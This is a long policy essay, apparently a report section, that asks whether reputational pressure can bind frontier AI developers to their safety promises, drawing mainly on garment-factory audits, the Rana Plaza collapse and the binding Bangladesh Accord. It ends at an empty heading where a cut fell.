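# Can reputational pressure over distant harms discipline frontier AI developers?

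## How pressure over distant harms becomes a rule for a company

Reputational pressure is the threat that customers, investors or staff will leave a company because of what they see it do. Distant harm is harm to people who are not the company's customers, investors or neighbours and who usually live in another country, such as a seamstress in Dhaka who sews for European shops or a family living below a mining company's waste dam. Companies face reputational pressure over distant harm when people in one country take up the cause of strangers in another and have some leverage over the company responsible. Over several decades, campaigners have used that leverage against clothing brands, chemical makers, mining groups and food traders, and the companies have responded with promises that vary widely in strength.

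When such promises become rules, they form a system of private governance, in which companies, unions, investors or campaign groups make and enforce rules for companies without a state. Mayer and Gereffi, in *Regulation and economic globalization*, describe it as taking over work that historically belonged to governments, above all limiting the damage that economic activity does to third parties. Vogel (2006), in *The Private Regulation of Global Corporate Conduct*, calls the version aimed at multinational firms "civil regulation". It grows in a gap between jurisdictions. The state where the factory stands may lack inspectors or prefer not to send them, while the state where the shoppers live has no authority over the factory. According to *Firm Participation in Voluntary Regulatory Initiatives* (Ahlquist and Mosley, 2021), the Bangladeshi government's willingness to overlook sweatshop conditions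 helped attract foreign orders.

Campaigning on this scale is routine. Economists writing on VoxEU, a site for economic research, used records of 102,532 campaigns by 4,343 groups against 11,429 firms between 2010 and 2019. But Nachum, Manning and Sen (2025) judge in *Consumers as regulators of global value chains' conduct* that efforts to improve conduct in global supply chains have made minimal progress.

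A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 2026. Its safety practices are how it tests models for danger, secures them, monitors their use, and decides whether to delay or halt them. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients may never have bought anything from the developer, and the harm is distant in the same sense as a garment worker's injury. But most of the evidence is on the developer's own machines, where outsiders can't easily see it. One remedy is an embedded evaluator, an outside tester who works inside the company with access like an employee's.

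### From a harm to a promise

Pressure over a distant harm becomes a rule for a company in several steps. Someone publicizes the harm and traces it to the company. Customers, investors or staff threaten to leave. The company promises something, and someone checks whether it keeps the promise. Distance makes every step harder, and if any step fails, the company has little reason to change.

Campaign groups do much to make harms known, and they tend to focus on companies close to home. Hatte and Koenig, in *The Geography of NGO Activism against Multinational Corporations*, estimated that a domestic firm is 3.45 times more likely to come under attack than a foreign one, and that foreign firms based in a country with a shared language draw 1.63 times more campaigns. They also estimated that doubling the distance cuts the number of campaigns by only about 13%. In most campaigns, the audience is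 familiar with either the company or the place. So a well-known brand's supplier in a remote district may attract a campaign, while an obscure company doing the same damage next door often will not.

Research on mining shows that tracing the harm to a company matters just as much. In *The Value of Names*, Kreitmeir, Lane and Raschky collected 354 attacks that killed 496 activists around mines in 31 countries between 1998 and 2019, and followed the share prices of the companies that press or campaign reports connected with the attacks. Those companies lost about 2% of their value within ten days, relative to what the market would have predicted. There was no significant loss for companies that had mines near the killings but were not named in the coverage, or for named companies when the killing happened on a day with a lot of other news.

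Someone must then threaten to stop dealing with the company. An injured worker abroad, unlike a cheated customer, has no purchases to withhold and must rely on other people to act. *What happens abroad, stays abroad* (Nardella, Surdu and Brammer, 2022) tested whether they do, using 2,401 reported incidents of misconduct at 465 American multinationals from 2005 to 2012 and each company's score in an annual reputation survey. Each extra incident in the United States went with a fall of 0.039 points on a score that averaged a little over 6. The fall was 0.027 for incidents in other Western countries and 0.011 for those in the rest of the world, and the last figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

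That last figure should be read with some caution, because it rests on 148 yearly observations of companies, against 645 for the United States, and its margin of error is wide enough to include a fall as large as the one for Western countries. Only 46 of the incidents concerned human rights or child labour; many more were disputes over competition or intellectual property. There is also evidence that distance does not reduce the damage to a company. The Strategic Management Society's *Yes, corporate social misbehavior harms your brand globally* summarises a study of 335 subsidiaries over nine years, in which misconduct hurt international sales wherever it happened.

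The mining results suggest that a distant harm can cost a company money if the harm is grave and the company is named in the news. Kreitmeir and colleagues estimate the median loss at $100–150 million in their June 2026 manuscript, although no company in the sample had been fined or convicted. Hedge funds cut their holdings by about 7.8%, while pension funds did not change theirs. New contracts with customers from countries that protect civil liberties fell by 19–21%, a smaller drop than the 32% in the 2025 version. But Kreitmeir and colleagues chose killings of activists because they are an extreme case. Even these losses did not stop the killings, which were more common where a company paid a larger share of the government's mining royalties. They interpret this as a sign that local people with money at stake keep the violence going regardless of the company's share price.

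Pressure also has to last after news coverage fades. A company makes its promise while the scandal is fresh, but somebody has to check months or years later whether the company kept it, in a place its customers will never visit. A check can also miss serious problems. Auditors had visited the Tazreen Fashion factory near Dhaka a few weeks before a fire killed at least 117 people there in November 2012.

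### What a company can promise

A code of conduct is a company's or industry's written promise about its behaviour, whether or not anyone enforces it. One example is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry adopted in 1989. An audit is a check of a company's or supplier's practices against a stated standard by someone other than the people being inspected, as in the visit to Tazreen. Certification is an outside body's formal statement that a site, product or company meets a standard, such as the one behind a fair-trade coffee label.

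A binding agreement is a commitment that an outside party can enforce through arbitration, a court or exclusion from the market. Under the Bangladesh Accord, a 2013 factory-safety agreement, two global union federations took two clothing brands to arbitration, and one brand agreed to pay $2 million for safety improvements at its suppliers.

These forms overlap. A code can come with audits, and an audit can lead to a certificate, without any of them binding the company. A cosmetic code improves a company's image without changing the practice it describes, and from the outside it can look much like a code that works.

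### Free-riding

The public often judges an industry as a whole. After a disaster, customers may think worse of every garment made in the same country, including those from companies that had spent money on safety. If some brands pay for safer factories and accidents become rarer, every brand that buys in that country looks better, including free-riders, which benefit from the industry's improved reputation without sharing the cost.

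Companies can free-ride on a safety scheme by not joining it. Ahlquist and Mosley used American customs records to find which importers of clothing from Bangladesh had joined either of the two safety schemes that followed the Rana Plaza factory collapse of 2013. They could attribute only a minority of the imports to members. Companies were more likely to join if they had consumer brands, had publicly traded shares or imported more, which fits the idea that exposure to pressure drives membership. A privately held firm selling cheap unbranded shirts has less to fear from a campaign and can leave the expense to others.

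A company can also free-ride by signing the code and doing little. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, call the result a "smoke screen" because outsiders find it harder to tell good performers from bad once both have signed, and the worst performers gain most from joining. Some collective effort can survive this, because a very large company may account for so much of its industry's reputation that it benefits from improving that reputation even if smaller rivals contribute nothing. King and Lenox give Du Pont as the example in chemicals.

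### When keeping the promise pays

Suppose a company has promised something and is deciding whether to do it. Complying costs C, which includes equipment and staff and also the time lost to rivals who carry on without the rule. (For an AI developer that lost time could be the largest part.) Breaking the promise costs nothing unless the breach comes to light, which happens with probability p. The company then pays S, the penalty it agreed to, and loses R, the custom, capital and staff that leave on exposure. The expected cost of a breach is p times the sum of S and R, so a company that weighs only money complies when

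p(S + R) > C

Staff belong in R because some are hard to replace. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) attributes the successes of AI workers' campaigns partly to the bargaining power they had because their skills were scarce.

In a hypothetical example, compliance costs a company $10 million a year. Under a code without inspection, a breach has a 5% chance of being discovered and carries no penalty, but discovery would cost the company $80 million in lost business. The expected cost of a breach is $4 million, so the company breaks its promise. If the code adds inspectors, who raise the chance of discovery to 50%, and an agreed penalty of $20 million, the expected cost rises to $50 million and the company complies. The increase comes mainly from inspection, because the same penalty without inspectors would raise the expected cost only to $5 million.

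The picture changes if the harm is so distant that exposure would cost the company only $15 million in lost business.

| Arrangement (invented figures, $ million) | p | S | R | p(S + R) | Company's choice when C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code without inspection | 0.05 | 0 | 80 | 4 | Breach |
| Inspection and penalty | 0.50 | 20 | 80 | 50 | Comply |
| Inspection alone, little public concern | 0.50 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 | Breach |
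| Inspection and penalty, little public concern | 0.50 | 20 | 15 | 17.5 | Comply |

When the public cares little, inspectors alone are no longer enough, and the penalty S makes the difference. This is the main reason to want a contract as well as a campaign. R depends on how much people care at the time of exposure, and it may be much smaller three years after a disaster. A company that agrees to S while people are angry is still bound by it after they have moved on.

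*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same inequality to companies that hold personal data under Indian law, also with illustrative figures. Compliance costs 100 million rupees, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion, the reputational loss is 1 billion, and there is a 15% chance that a breach occurs and draws a sanction. Breaking the rule therefore costs 525 million rupees on average, and compliance would be cheaper at any probability above about 3%. The paper concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. That follows from the assumed fine, which is already 25 times the cost of complying. In the formula, doubling the probability p has the same effect as doubling the combined fine and reputational loss, S + R, and many private codes have no fine.

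Managers do not always calculate like this. King and Lenox set out a rival view, in which embarrassment before fellow chief executives, new professional norms and shared know-how lead companies to comply without formal penalties. The inequality can account for embarrassment, which adds to R, and know-how, which lowers C, but it does not so easily account for a change in what managers value. After testing this view on the chemical industry, King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

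### Five questions for telling binding from cosmetic

Outsiders cannot measure p, S, R and C directly, but they can get a fair idea of them from the terms of a company's promise. Five questions help identify the terms that matter.

1. Is the duty precise enough to breach? Responsible Care's pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving a level. As King and Lenox point out, a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. No inspector can find a breach of a duty like that, so p is close to zero.
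2. Does an inspector whom the company does not control see the evidence? A supplier that picks and pays its own auditor, or a company that grades itself, has a good deal of influence over p.
3. Are the findings public, with the company's name on them? Customers and investors cannot react to a report they never see, and the mining companies that escaped mention in the press kept their value. Secret findings can still lead to a penalty, but they leave R at nothing.
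4. Can an outsider impose a cost? Here S depends on who holds the power to claim it. Fellow members of a trade association may be reluctant to punish one of their own, and in the United States antitrust rules often restrict what they can do. A union with a right to arbitration has neither problem.
5. How costly is it to leave? The inequality assumes that the company stays. If quitting costs less than complying and less than the expected cost of a breach, it will quit. Leaving can also mean leaving the country: Disney stopped producing in Bangladesh, citing the risk to its reputation, which protected Disney and did nothing for the workers.

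The same questions apply to a soy trader's pledge, a standard for mine-waste dams or an AI developer's safety policy. They also overlap with the features of effective self-regulation that King, the chemical study's co-author, identifies in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*: coercion from outside the industry, impartial evaluation and a forum for revising the rules as circumstances change. The forum matters because a precise duty can go out of date, and it will do so sooner in a fast-moving industry.

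The five questions do not cover the government of the place where the harm happens. Ahlquist and Mosley think local political institutions may be the greatest obstacle to private schemes, which seem to work best as a supplement to public enforcement. An agreement could do well on all five questions and still fail because a ministry or a court will not let the inspectors in.

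## Clothing brands' codes and factory audits before 2013

In the early 1990s Nike designed and advertised its shoes but made almost none of them. Contractors in Indonesia and elsewhere in Asia ran the factories. When campaigners publicized low pay and abuse there, Nike at first replied that the workers were not its employees. Few critics accepted this, and in 1992 the company issued a code of conduct for its suppliers. In 1998 its co-founder, Phil Knight, admitted in a speech in Washington that the Nike product had become synonymous with "slave wages, forced overtime and arbitrary abuse".

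In 1996 campaigners traced a clothing line that Walmart sold under the name of the television presenter Kathie Lee Gifford to a Honduran factory where children worked. The Clinton administration then brought brands, unions and human rights groups together to write a common code. These talks led in 1999 to the Fair Labor Association, which sends outside monitors to a sample of its member brands' suppliers. The unions had already left the talks, partly because the code did not require a living wage. In 2000 American students and their allies set up a rival body, the Worker Rights Consortium, which has no member companies and investigates factories that make university-branded clothing.

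Most brands turned to commercial auditors instead. Some used their own codes, and others relied on shared labour standards such as SA8000, which the American non-profit Social Accountability International launched in 1997, or the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), which European retailers founded in 2003. A factory that failed an audit could lose its orders, but the brands risked little under these schemes, because no union or worker could take them to arbitration for ignoring the auditors' findings.

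### How a factory audit works

The brand chooses the standard, and either the brand or the factory hires an auditing company. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022), which draws on interviews with 20 current and former auditors, describes the usual procedure. The factory may know the exact date of the visit, only the period in which to expect it, or neither. The auditors spend at most a few days on site, where they inspect the building, read wage and attendance records, and interview managers and workers. They then send a list of violations and suggested corrections to whoever paid for the audit. Under a certification scheme, the factory gets time to correct the violations and then receives a certificate valid for six months to three years.

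Auditors usually interview workers inside the factory, where managers can see who is interviewed. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour groups based in Amsterdam, points out that the audit report goes only to the brand or factory that ordered it. The workers, the government and the other brands that buy from the factory don't learn what the auditors found. A brand that dislikes the findings can quietly take its orders elsewhere.

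Factory audits are cheap. Human Rights Watch cites an academic analysis of a supplier to 70 brands, where each audit cost between $645 and $3,700. In nearly half the cases, the brand made the factory pay.

Frequent audits do not make up for short ones. In 2015 auditors made 26 visits to the Hansae complex in Vietnam, where nearly 8,500 people sewed for Nike and other brands, and 20 of those visits lasted a single day. Employees whom the Worker Rights Consortium interviewed off-site that year described verbal abuse, forced overtime and the dismissal of pregnant women. Nike at first refused to let the consortium into the complex but relented after a campaign by American students. The consortium and the Fair Labor Association then investigated jointly and also found extensive wage theft and workers collapsing from heat and overwork.

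### What the pressure achieved

Anti-sweatshop campaigns raised wages in Indonesia. Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism*, compared wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting factories before and after campaigns began in the targeted regions and industries. Real wages at the targeted firms rose substantially, but their profits and investment fell, and the smaller plants became more likely to close.

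The best-known figure, a 50% rise in real wages for unskilled workers at targeted plants, comes from an earlier version, Harrison and Scorse's *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004). That rise reflects both the campaigns and a higher legal minimum wage. The higher minimum wage reduced unskilled employment, but the campaigns did not, because surviving plants hired enough people to offset the jobs lost to plant closures.

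Harrison and Scorse used manufacturing data for 1990 to 1996, before the Fair Labor Association existed and when paid auditing had barely begun. The wage gains are therefore better evidence for the effect of threats to a brand's name than for that of inspection. Wages are also an easy target for a campaign, since anyone with a payslip can compare it with the legal minimum.

Evidence on the audits themselves is less encouraging. *Does monitoring improve labor standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) analysed Nike's audit records for more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries from 1998 to 2005. Despite Nike's considerable effort, monitoring alone brought only limited improvement. Conditions improved more where suppliers also got help with scheduling their work and raising efficiency. The results rely on these records, so they would miss any abuse the auditors missed.

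Nike later tried the second approach on a larger scale by encouraging clothing suppliers to adopt lean manufacturing, a way of organizing production to cut waste and delay. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017) compares more than 300 factories in 11 developing countries over time. Adoption was associated with a fall of 15 percentage points in violations of labour standards, mainly those on wages and working hours, but there was no effect on health and safety. Better production planning may reduce the need for overtime, but it does not give a factory a new reason to install fire escapes.

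### Ali Enterprises, Tazreen and Rana Plaza

On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed 260 people, according to *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan*, a report by ECCHR, a Berlin legal organization that worked with the victims' families. The factory's main customer was the German discount chain KiK. The Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000 on 20 August, three weeks before the fire, after an audit by a Pakistani subcontractor. Social Accountability International's *Q & A* (2012) confirms the certification date. KiK had also commissioned its own checks, and said in a statement published in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi* that an independent firm had audited the factory four times, until no fire-safety findings remained.

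RINA (2018) maintains that the factory met the standard at the time of the audit, about two months before the fire, and that conditions changed afterwards. Managers can block an exit quickly, but *Fatal Fashion*, a report on the Karachi and Tazreen fires summarised in EHS Today's *Are Wal-Mart’s Clothes Washed in Blood?*, described obvious structural faults and falsified fire-drill records. RINA has declined to release its audit report for legal reasons, so outsiders cannot check its account. The certificate may even have done harm because, as the Clean Clothes Campaign argues, neither the owners nor KiK had an incentive to improve a factory that already counted as safe.

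Inspectors found safety problems at Tazreen Fashions before the fire of 24 November 2012, which killed between 111 and 124 people, depending on the count. An assessor working for Walmart rated the factory "high risk" in May 2011 (WBUR 2012). In December 2011, inspectors acting for one of Walmart's Canadian suppliers recorded inadequate firefighting equipment and partly blocked exits and stairwells (Human Rights Watch 2013). Auditors working under the BSCI scheme also found safety violations, but EHS Today reports that their findings went into a confidential database and nobody followed them up.

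Walmart had officially dropped the Tazreen factory after its inspectors' findings. But documents that activists recovered from the ruins suggest intermediaries placed at least six orders there on Walmart's behalf in the year before the fire. Walmart replied that a supplier had subcontracted the work without permission. A survivor told Human Rights Watch that inspectors gave notice of their visits, so staff could fill the fire buckets with sand. The building had nine storeys but permission for only three, and it had no fire escape.

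Auditors also visited factories in Rana Plaza, the Dhaka building whose collapse in April 2013 killed more than 1,100 people. In June 2012 the German company TÜV Rheinland spent three working days on a BSCI audit of Phantom Apparel, one of the five factories inside. The company later argued that such audits do not cover building safety. Yet the Clean Clothes Campaign quotes the audit report as praising the "good construction quality", at a time when the owner was illegally adding floors. A buyer reading that sentence could not have known that the auditors considered the structure outside their task. The auditors also missed child labour, which TÜV Rheinland agreed was within their task.

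The auditors faced few consequences for these mistakes. BSCI did not penalize TÜV Rheinland. Bangladeshi workers sued the Canadian retailer Loblaws and another auditing company, Bureau Veritas, over an audit elsewhere in Rana Plaza, but the court dismissed the case on procedural grounds in 2017. RINA refused to pay compensation when lawyers for 180 affected families asked for mediation.

### Why auditors misreport

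Some auditors are careless and some lack the training to judge a building, but auditors also have a financial reason to underreport problems, since reporting them may lose the client to a competitor. Human Rights Watch cites an analysis of 16,795 audits at 5,819 factories between 2004 and 2006, in which auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. This could also be because the factories that paid for their own audits had fewer violations.

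*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that avoided this problem by assigning the payment arrangement at random. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator, which already required high-polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year. Under the rules, an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to practise, but plants shopped around for auditors and paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) per audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost an estimated 40,000 rupees, which suggests that many auditors never took all the samples.

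The researchers took 473 plants, and by lottery put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers, instead of the plant, chose the auditor, again at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
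- In the second year the auditor's fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the same colleges check a sample of those plants too, without telling the auditors. For dust from boiler chimneys, the plants' auditors reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Most of the false readings were slightly below the limit, where they would attract no attention.

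| Dust readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors the plants had hired falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut that rate by about 80%. Several auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

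In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average emissions at plants under the new rules were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

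Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, for instance, a plant could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen. Auditors who rely on a client for future work have a similar problem even if their fee is fixed, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) raises this risk for auditors of AI developers.

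A clothing brand could copy all four changes and still benefit less than Gujarat did. Honest auditors there raised p, the chance that a breach comes to light, where the regulator was already imposing S, the penalty. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten of these plants. At Tazreen, inspectors had already reported the blocked exits, so paying them better would have revealed nothing new about that danger. Some abuses are also much harder to measure than dust. When ELEVATE, a large auditing company, surveyed garment workers in Bangladesh, 30% reported having seen or experienced sexual harassment. Its auditors identified inhumane treatment of any kind in only 0.18% of their audits over the same period, even though each audit covers a whole factory.

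### Audit reliability since 2013

Auditing grew after Rana Plaza, and suppliers in Bangladesh now complain of "audit fatigue", according to a University of Southern Denmark paper that Wood (2025) reports on. More audits have not made the results trustworthy. The Conversation's *Why apparel brands’ efforts to police their supply chains aren’t working* describes a study of 40,458 factory audits in 13 countries, about 45% of which relied on falsified or unreliable information. The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones, so brands that believed them would have thought conditions were improving when they were not.

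Factories work hard to deceive auditors. Human Rights Watch describes consultants who coach workers on their answers and help produce fake documents. Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021) reports evidence of deception at most of the worksites in the group's published investigations since 2019, though a group looking for abuse will tend to pick bad factories.

*Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (Partners for Dignity & Rights, 2025) follows three auditing companies through disputes over unpaid wages and severance that began in the 2020 pandemic, and concludes that each did more to delay workers' claims than to help them. The report comes from an advocacy group that chose the three cases to illustrate a problem, but its conclusion fits the auditors' commercial position, since their client is the brand or the factory. In 2023, Transparentem found evidence of forced labour at a Mauritian supplier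 to the Dutch chain WE Fashion, where workers had not dared to speak freely to commercial auditors. SOMO, a Dutch research group, reports that WE Fashion ended the relationship in July 2025.

Subcontracting, through which Tazreen kept receiving Walmart's orders, remains a weak point. In *The governance of global supply chains*, Iqbal (2026) interviewed suppliers, company directors, union leaders and activists in Bangladesh and found that voluntary schemes do some good but often fail once a supplier passes the work on. The brand has less influence there, and its auditors may not know that the second factory exists.

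## The Bangladesh Accord on factory safety

Rana Plaza was an office building in Savar, an industrial area of Dhaka. Garment factories on its upper floors made clothes for Benetton, Primark, The Children's Place and other foreign brands. Workers had told managers they feared the building was unsafe, and it closed briefly. On the morning of 24 April 2013 the factory owners ordered them back inside, and the building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people and injuring about 2,500. Nineteen days later H&M, the largest buyer of Bangladeshi clothing, announced that it would sign a binding safety agreement with two global union federations. The agreement's main terms had been available to brands for more than a year, but only two companies had accepted them.

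### How the agreement came about

Unions and campaigners had worked on the plan since 2010. Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network's *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013) traces it to a fire in February 2010 at the Garib & Garib sweater factory, which killed 21 workers. Some of the factory's customers later claimed that they had already found safety risks there and stopped ordering. They had told neither the authorities nor the other buyers, and the factory kept operating. In December 2010, another 29 workers died at a supplier to Gap, Target and other American companies, less than two weeks after brands, unions and manufacturers had met in Dhaka to discuss safety. The *Joint Memorandum of Understanding on Fire and Building Safety* (2012), the first signed version of the plan, cites a government count of 414 garment workers killed in fires between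 2006 and 2009.

PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, signed that memorandum in March 2012, and the German retailer Tchibo followed in September. Gap helped write the text, then withdrew and announced its own programme. The plan needed four major buyers before it could start. For seven months the unions asked other companies to join, and none did, even after the Tazreen fire in November. Walmart, Tesco, Carrefour and Migros instead proposed a looser scheme with no binding way to settle disputes.

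Five days after Rana Plaza fell, brands, unions and campaigners held a meeting, arranged before the collapse, to merge the two proposals. Joint drafting broke down, and on 5 May the union federations IndustriALL and UNI issued their own text and gave the brands until 15 May to accept it. H&M signed on 13 May, almost forty companies followed within days, and by 4 July 67 had signed. The campaigners who wrote this history also helped to write the agreement, so they naturally present the companies' hesitations as foot-dragging. But the dates make it hard to credit the disaster alone for the agreement. The unions could set a ten-day deadline only because they had a finished draft, and anyone who hopes to bind AI developers after an accident would need one too.

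The companies won some changes to the agreement. They had asked for a five-year programme instead of a two-year one, and in return the unions dropped a clause requiring brands that left an unsafe factory to move their orders to another factory in Bangladesh. The companies also got more freedom over how to pay for repairs. Campaign groups lost their seats on the governing body and became witnesses to the agreement.

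### What the brands signed

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) has 25 clauses, and a handful of them do most of the work.

Each brand had to give a steering committee the names of all its Bangladeshi suppliers, including subcontractors, and keep the list up to date. This addressed the hidden subcontracting that had kept Walmart's orders going to Tazreen. The committee published a combined list, but it did not link brands to factories, so a shopper could learn that a factory had locked exits without learning which brands bought from it.

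A chief safety inspector, who could not also work for any company, union or factory, chose the inspection staff. The steering committee appointed the inspector but could not interfere with the timing of visits or the publication of reports, except for clear malfeasance or incompetence. The report went to the factory's managers, its worker representatives and the brands within two weeks of a visit, and was published with the repair plan within six weeks. If a building looked about to fail, the inspector had to warn the workers' side immediately.

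Brands then had to make their suppliers carry out the repairs on a fixed schedule and keep paying workers for up to six months if a factory closed for the work. A supplier that refused would get a notice, then a warning, and finally lose the brand's orders. Because this threat could leave factory owners to pay for all the repairs, the brands also promised to negotiate prices that made the work "financially feasible". They could make the repairs affordable in other ways, such as loans, joint investment or direct payment. They also promised to keep order volumes steady for two years with their main suppliers, as long as the business remained commercially viable.

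Both union federations signed the contract as parties. They and the companies had equal numbers of seats on the steering committee, up to three each, under a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labour agency. If a union believed a brand had broken its commitments, the committee had 21 days to decide by majority vote, and either side could then appeal to binding arbitration. Courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award. The earlier codes had not given unions the power to take brands to binding arbitration.

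The Accord was drafted hurriedly. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II* (2013) pointed out that the arbitration clause left gaps for a court or the arbitrators to fill, including the place of arbitration and the governing law. The term "financially feasible" was also vague for a duty that could cost a brand millions.

### The Alliance

Walmart, Gap, Target and other mainly North American companies refused to join the Accord. According to *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024), the American retailers objected to the unions' participation and to legally binding arbitration. In July 2013 they launched the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which eventually had 29 members and, like the Accord, was to run for five years. The table compares the Accord's text with the Alliance's *Members Agreement*.

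| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier list | Public, without buyers' names | Public, without buyers' names |
| Inspectors | An independent chief inspector picks them | Each member picks from a list that experts under the Alliance's board approve |
| Findings | Full report and repair plan public within six weeks | Full report to members, monthly summary to the public |
| Paying for repairs | Brands must make repairs affordable | Members may offer loans if they wish, on their own terms |
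| Factories that fall short | Brand must warn them, then stop buying | Each member decides how to deal with factories at risk |
| Unions | Co-sign, with as many seats as the companies | Do not sign |
| Enforcement | Arbitration, then the courts | Outsiders have no rights, and members waive claims against one another |
| Leaving early | No provision | Exit fee, unless the member stops buying from Bangladesh |
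| Highest yearly fee | $500,000 | $1 million |

The last two rows don't fully fit the usual contrast between a strict Accord and a lax Alliance. A top-tier Alliance member that resigned after one year would have paid $2 million of its $5 million in dues and still owed the other $3 million, which is more than a token sum. The largest members also accepted fees up to twice the Accord's maximum, which suggests that they worried less about the cost of inspections than about legal claims and an open-ended bill for repairs.

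The Alliance also grew stricter over time. In its 2013 *Comparison*, Clean Clothes Campaign complained that the Alliance gave workers no right to refuse dangerous work. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety's *Members Agreement Amendment 1* (2014) added this right, but only for imminent and serious danger to life. Under the Accord, a worker needed only a reasonable belief that the work was unsafe. The Alliance later began to publish its inspection reports as well. In practice, a factory that failed to cooperate lost the orders of every Alliance member, and the Alliance suspended 179 factories in this way.

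The Alliance never gave outsiders a way to act against a member. A union that thought Walmart was paying too little for a supplier to install fire doors could only complain to Walmart.

### Which companies signed

Joining the Accord or the Alliance meant paying fees and possibly repair costs, and the Accord also exposed its members to legal claims. Ahlquist and Mosley used customs records covering nearly 100,000 shipments to 1,356 importers between 2011 and 2015. Of these importers, 24 had signed the Accord or belonged to a company that had, and 29 had joined the Alliance or belonged to a company that had. Fruit of the Loom was in both groups.

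Consumer-facing companies, public companies and larger importers were more likely to join both schemes, but by different margins. A publicly traded company was about three times as likely as a similar private one to join the Accord, and fifteen times as likely to join the Alliance. Companies at the upper quartile of import volume were twice as likely to join the Accord as those at the lower quartile, and more than three times as likely to join the Alliance. Companies headquartered in the United States were 85% less likely to sign the Accord, but there was no clear difference for the Alliance.

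Accord signatories received only 4% of the volume in these American records, and Alliance members 13%. Both figures are minimums, because some importers hide their names from customs databases and the records cover perhaps 40–50% of American clothing imports from Bangladesh by value. Boudreau says Alliance members accounted for most North American garment imports from the country, and their true share may well be somewhere between that and 13%. Most Accord signatories were European, and their shipments to European ports do not appear in American records.

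The Accord covered a much larger share of factories than of imports. In evidence to the US Senate, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh (2014) estimated that its 151 brands bought from 1,800 factories with more than two million workers, over half of the country's garment workforce. Many factories sew for several buyers, so one signatory's orders could bring inspectors into a factory that also supplied other brands. This was good for workers, but it also let those brands free-ride.

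### The two arbitrations

According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), IndustriALL and UNI used the Accord's arbitration clause against two global fashion brands in 2016, filing against one on 8 July and the other on 11 October. The Accord had left the procedure open, so the parties had to agree on rules and a place, and they chose The Hague. The three arbitrators did not formally take up the cases until February 2017, seven months after the first filing.

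In September 2017 the tribunal ruled that it had jurisdiction and that the claims could go ahead. As a compromise between public and private interests, it allowed the basic facts of the cases to be made public but not the names of the brands. A hearing on whether the brands had broken the agreement was due in March 2018, but both settled before then, the first in December 2017 for an undisclosed sum and the second in January 2018. Both had to meet conditions by the end of April, and the tribunal closed the cases on 17 July 2018 after the parties confirmed that the brands had done so.

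The second settlement is better documented. IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018) reports that when the unions filed, none of the brand's known suppliers had finished their repairs, and all still had at least one high-risk hazard. Some had no sprinklers or fire doors. The unions argued that the brand had neither pressed its factories to make timely repairs nor made the repairs affordable. The brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a union fund for supply-chain workers.

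That comes to about $13,000 a factory, which is modest for a building that needs sprinklers. The claim seems to have prompted some suppliers to make repairs before any money was paid. One went from completing about 50% of its repairs to more than 90% in the year after the filing, but many others were still near 50% when the brand settled.

The arbitrations gave S, the agreed penalty, a real value for the first time in the industry. Because the brands' names stayed secret, R, the loss of custom, was close to zero, and competitors that had paid for repairs got no credit by comparison. Secrecy may have helped the unions to settle, since a company will pay something to keep its name out of the news, but it also meant that the public could learn nothing about that company from the case.

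It is also unclear how often unions could repeat this. The law firm Covington & Burling represented them for free, and the first case took 17 months to settle. No arbitrator decided what "financially feasible" requires. Still, the threat was credible enough that two brands paid. The next version of the agreement fixed the procedural gap by naming The Hague and the Permanent Court of Arbitration in advance.

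### What changed in the factories

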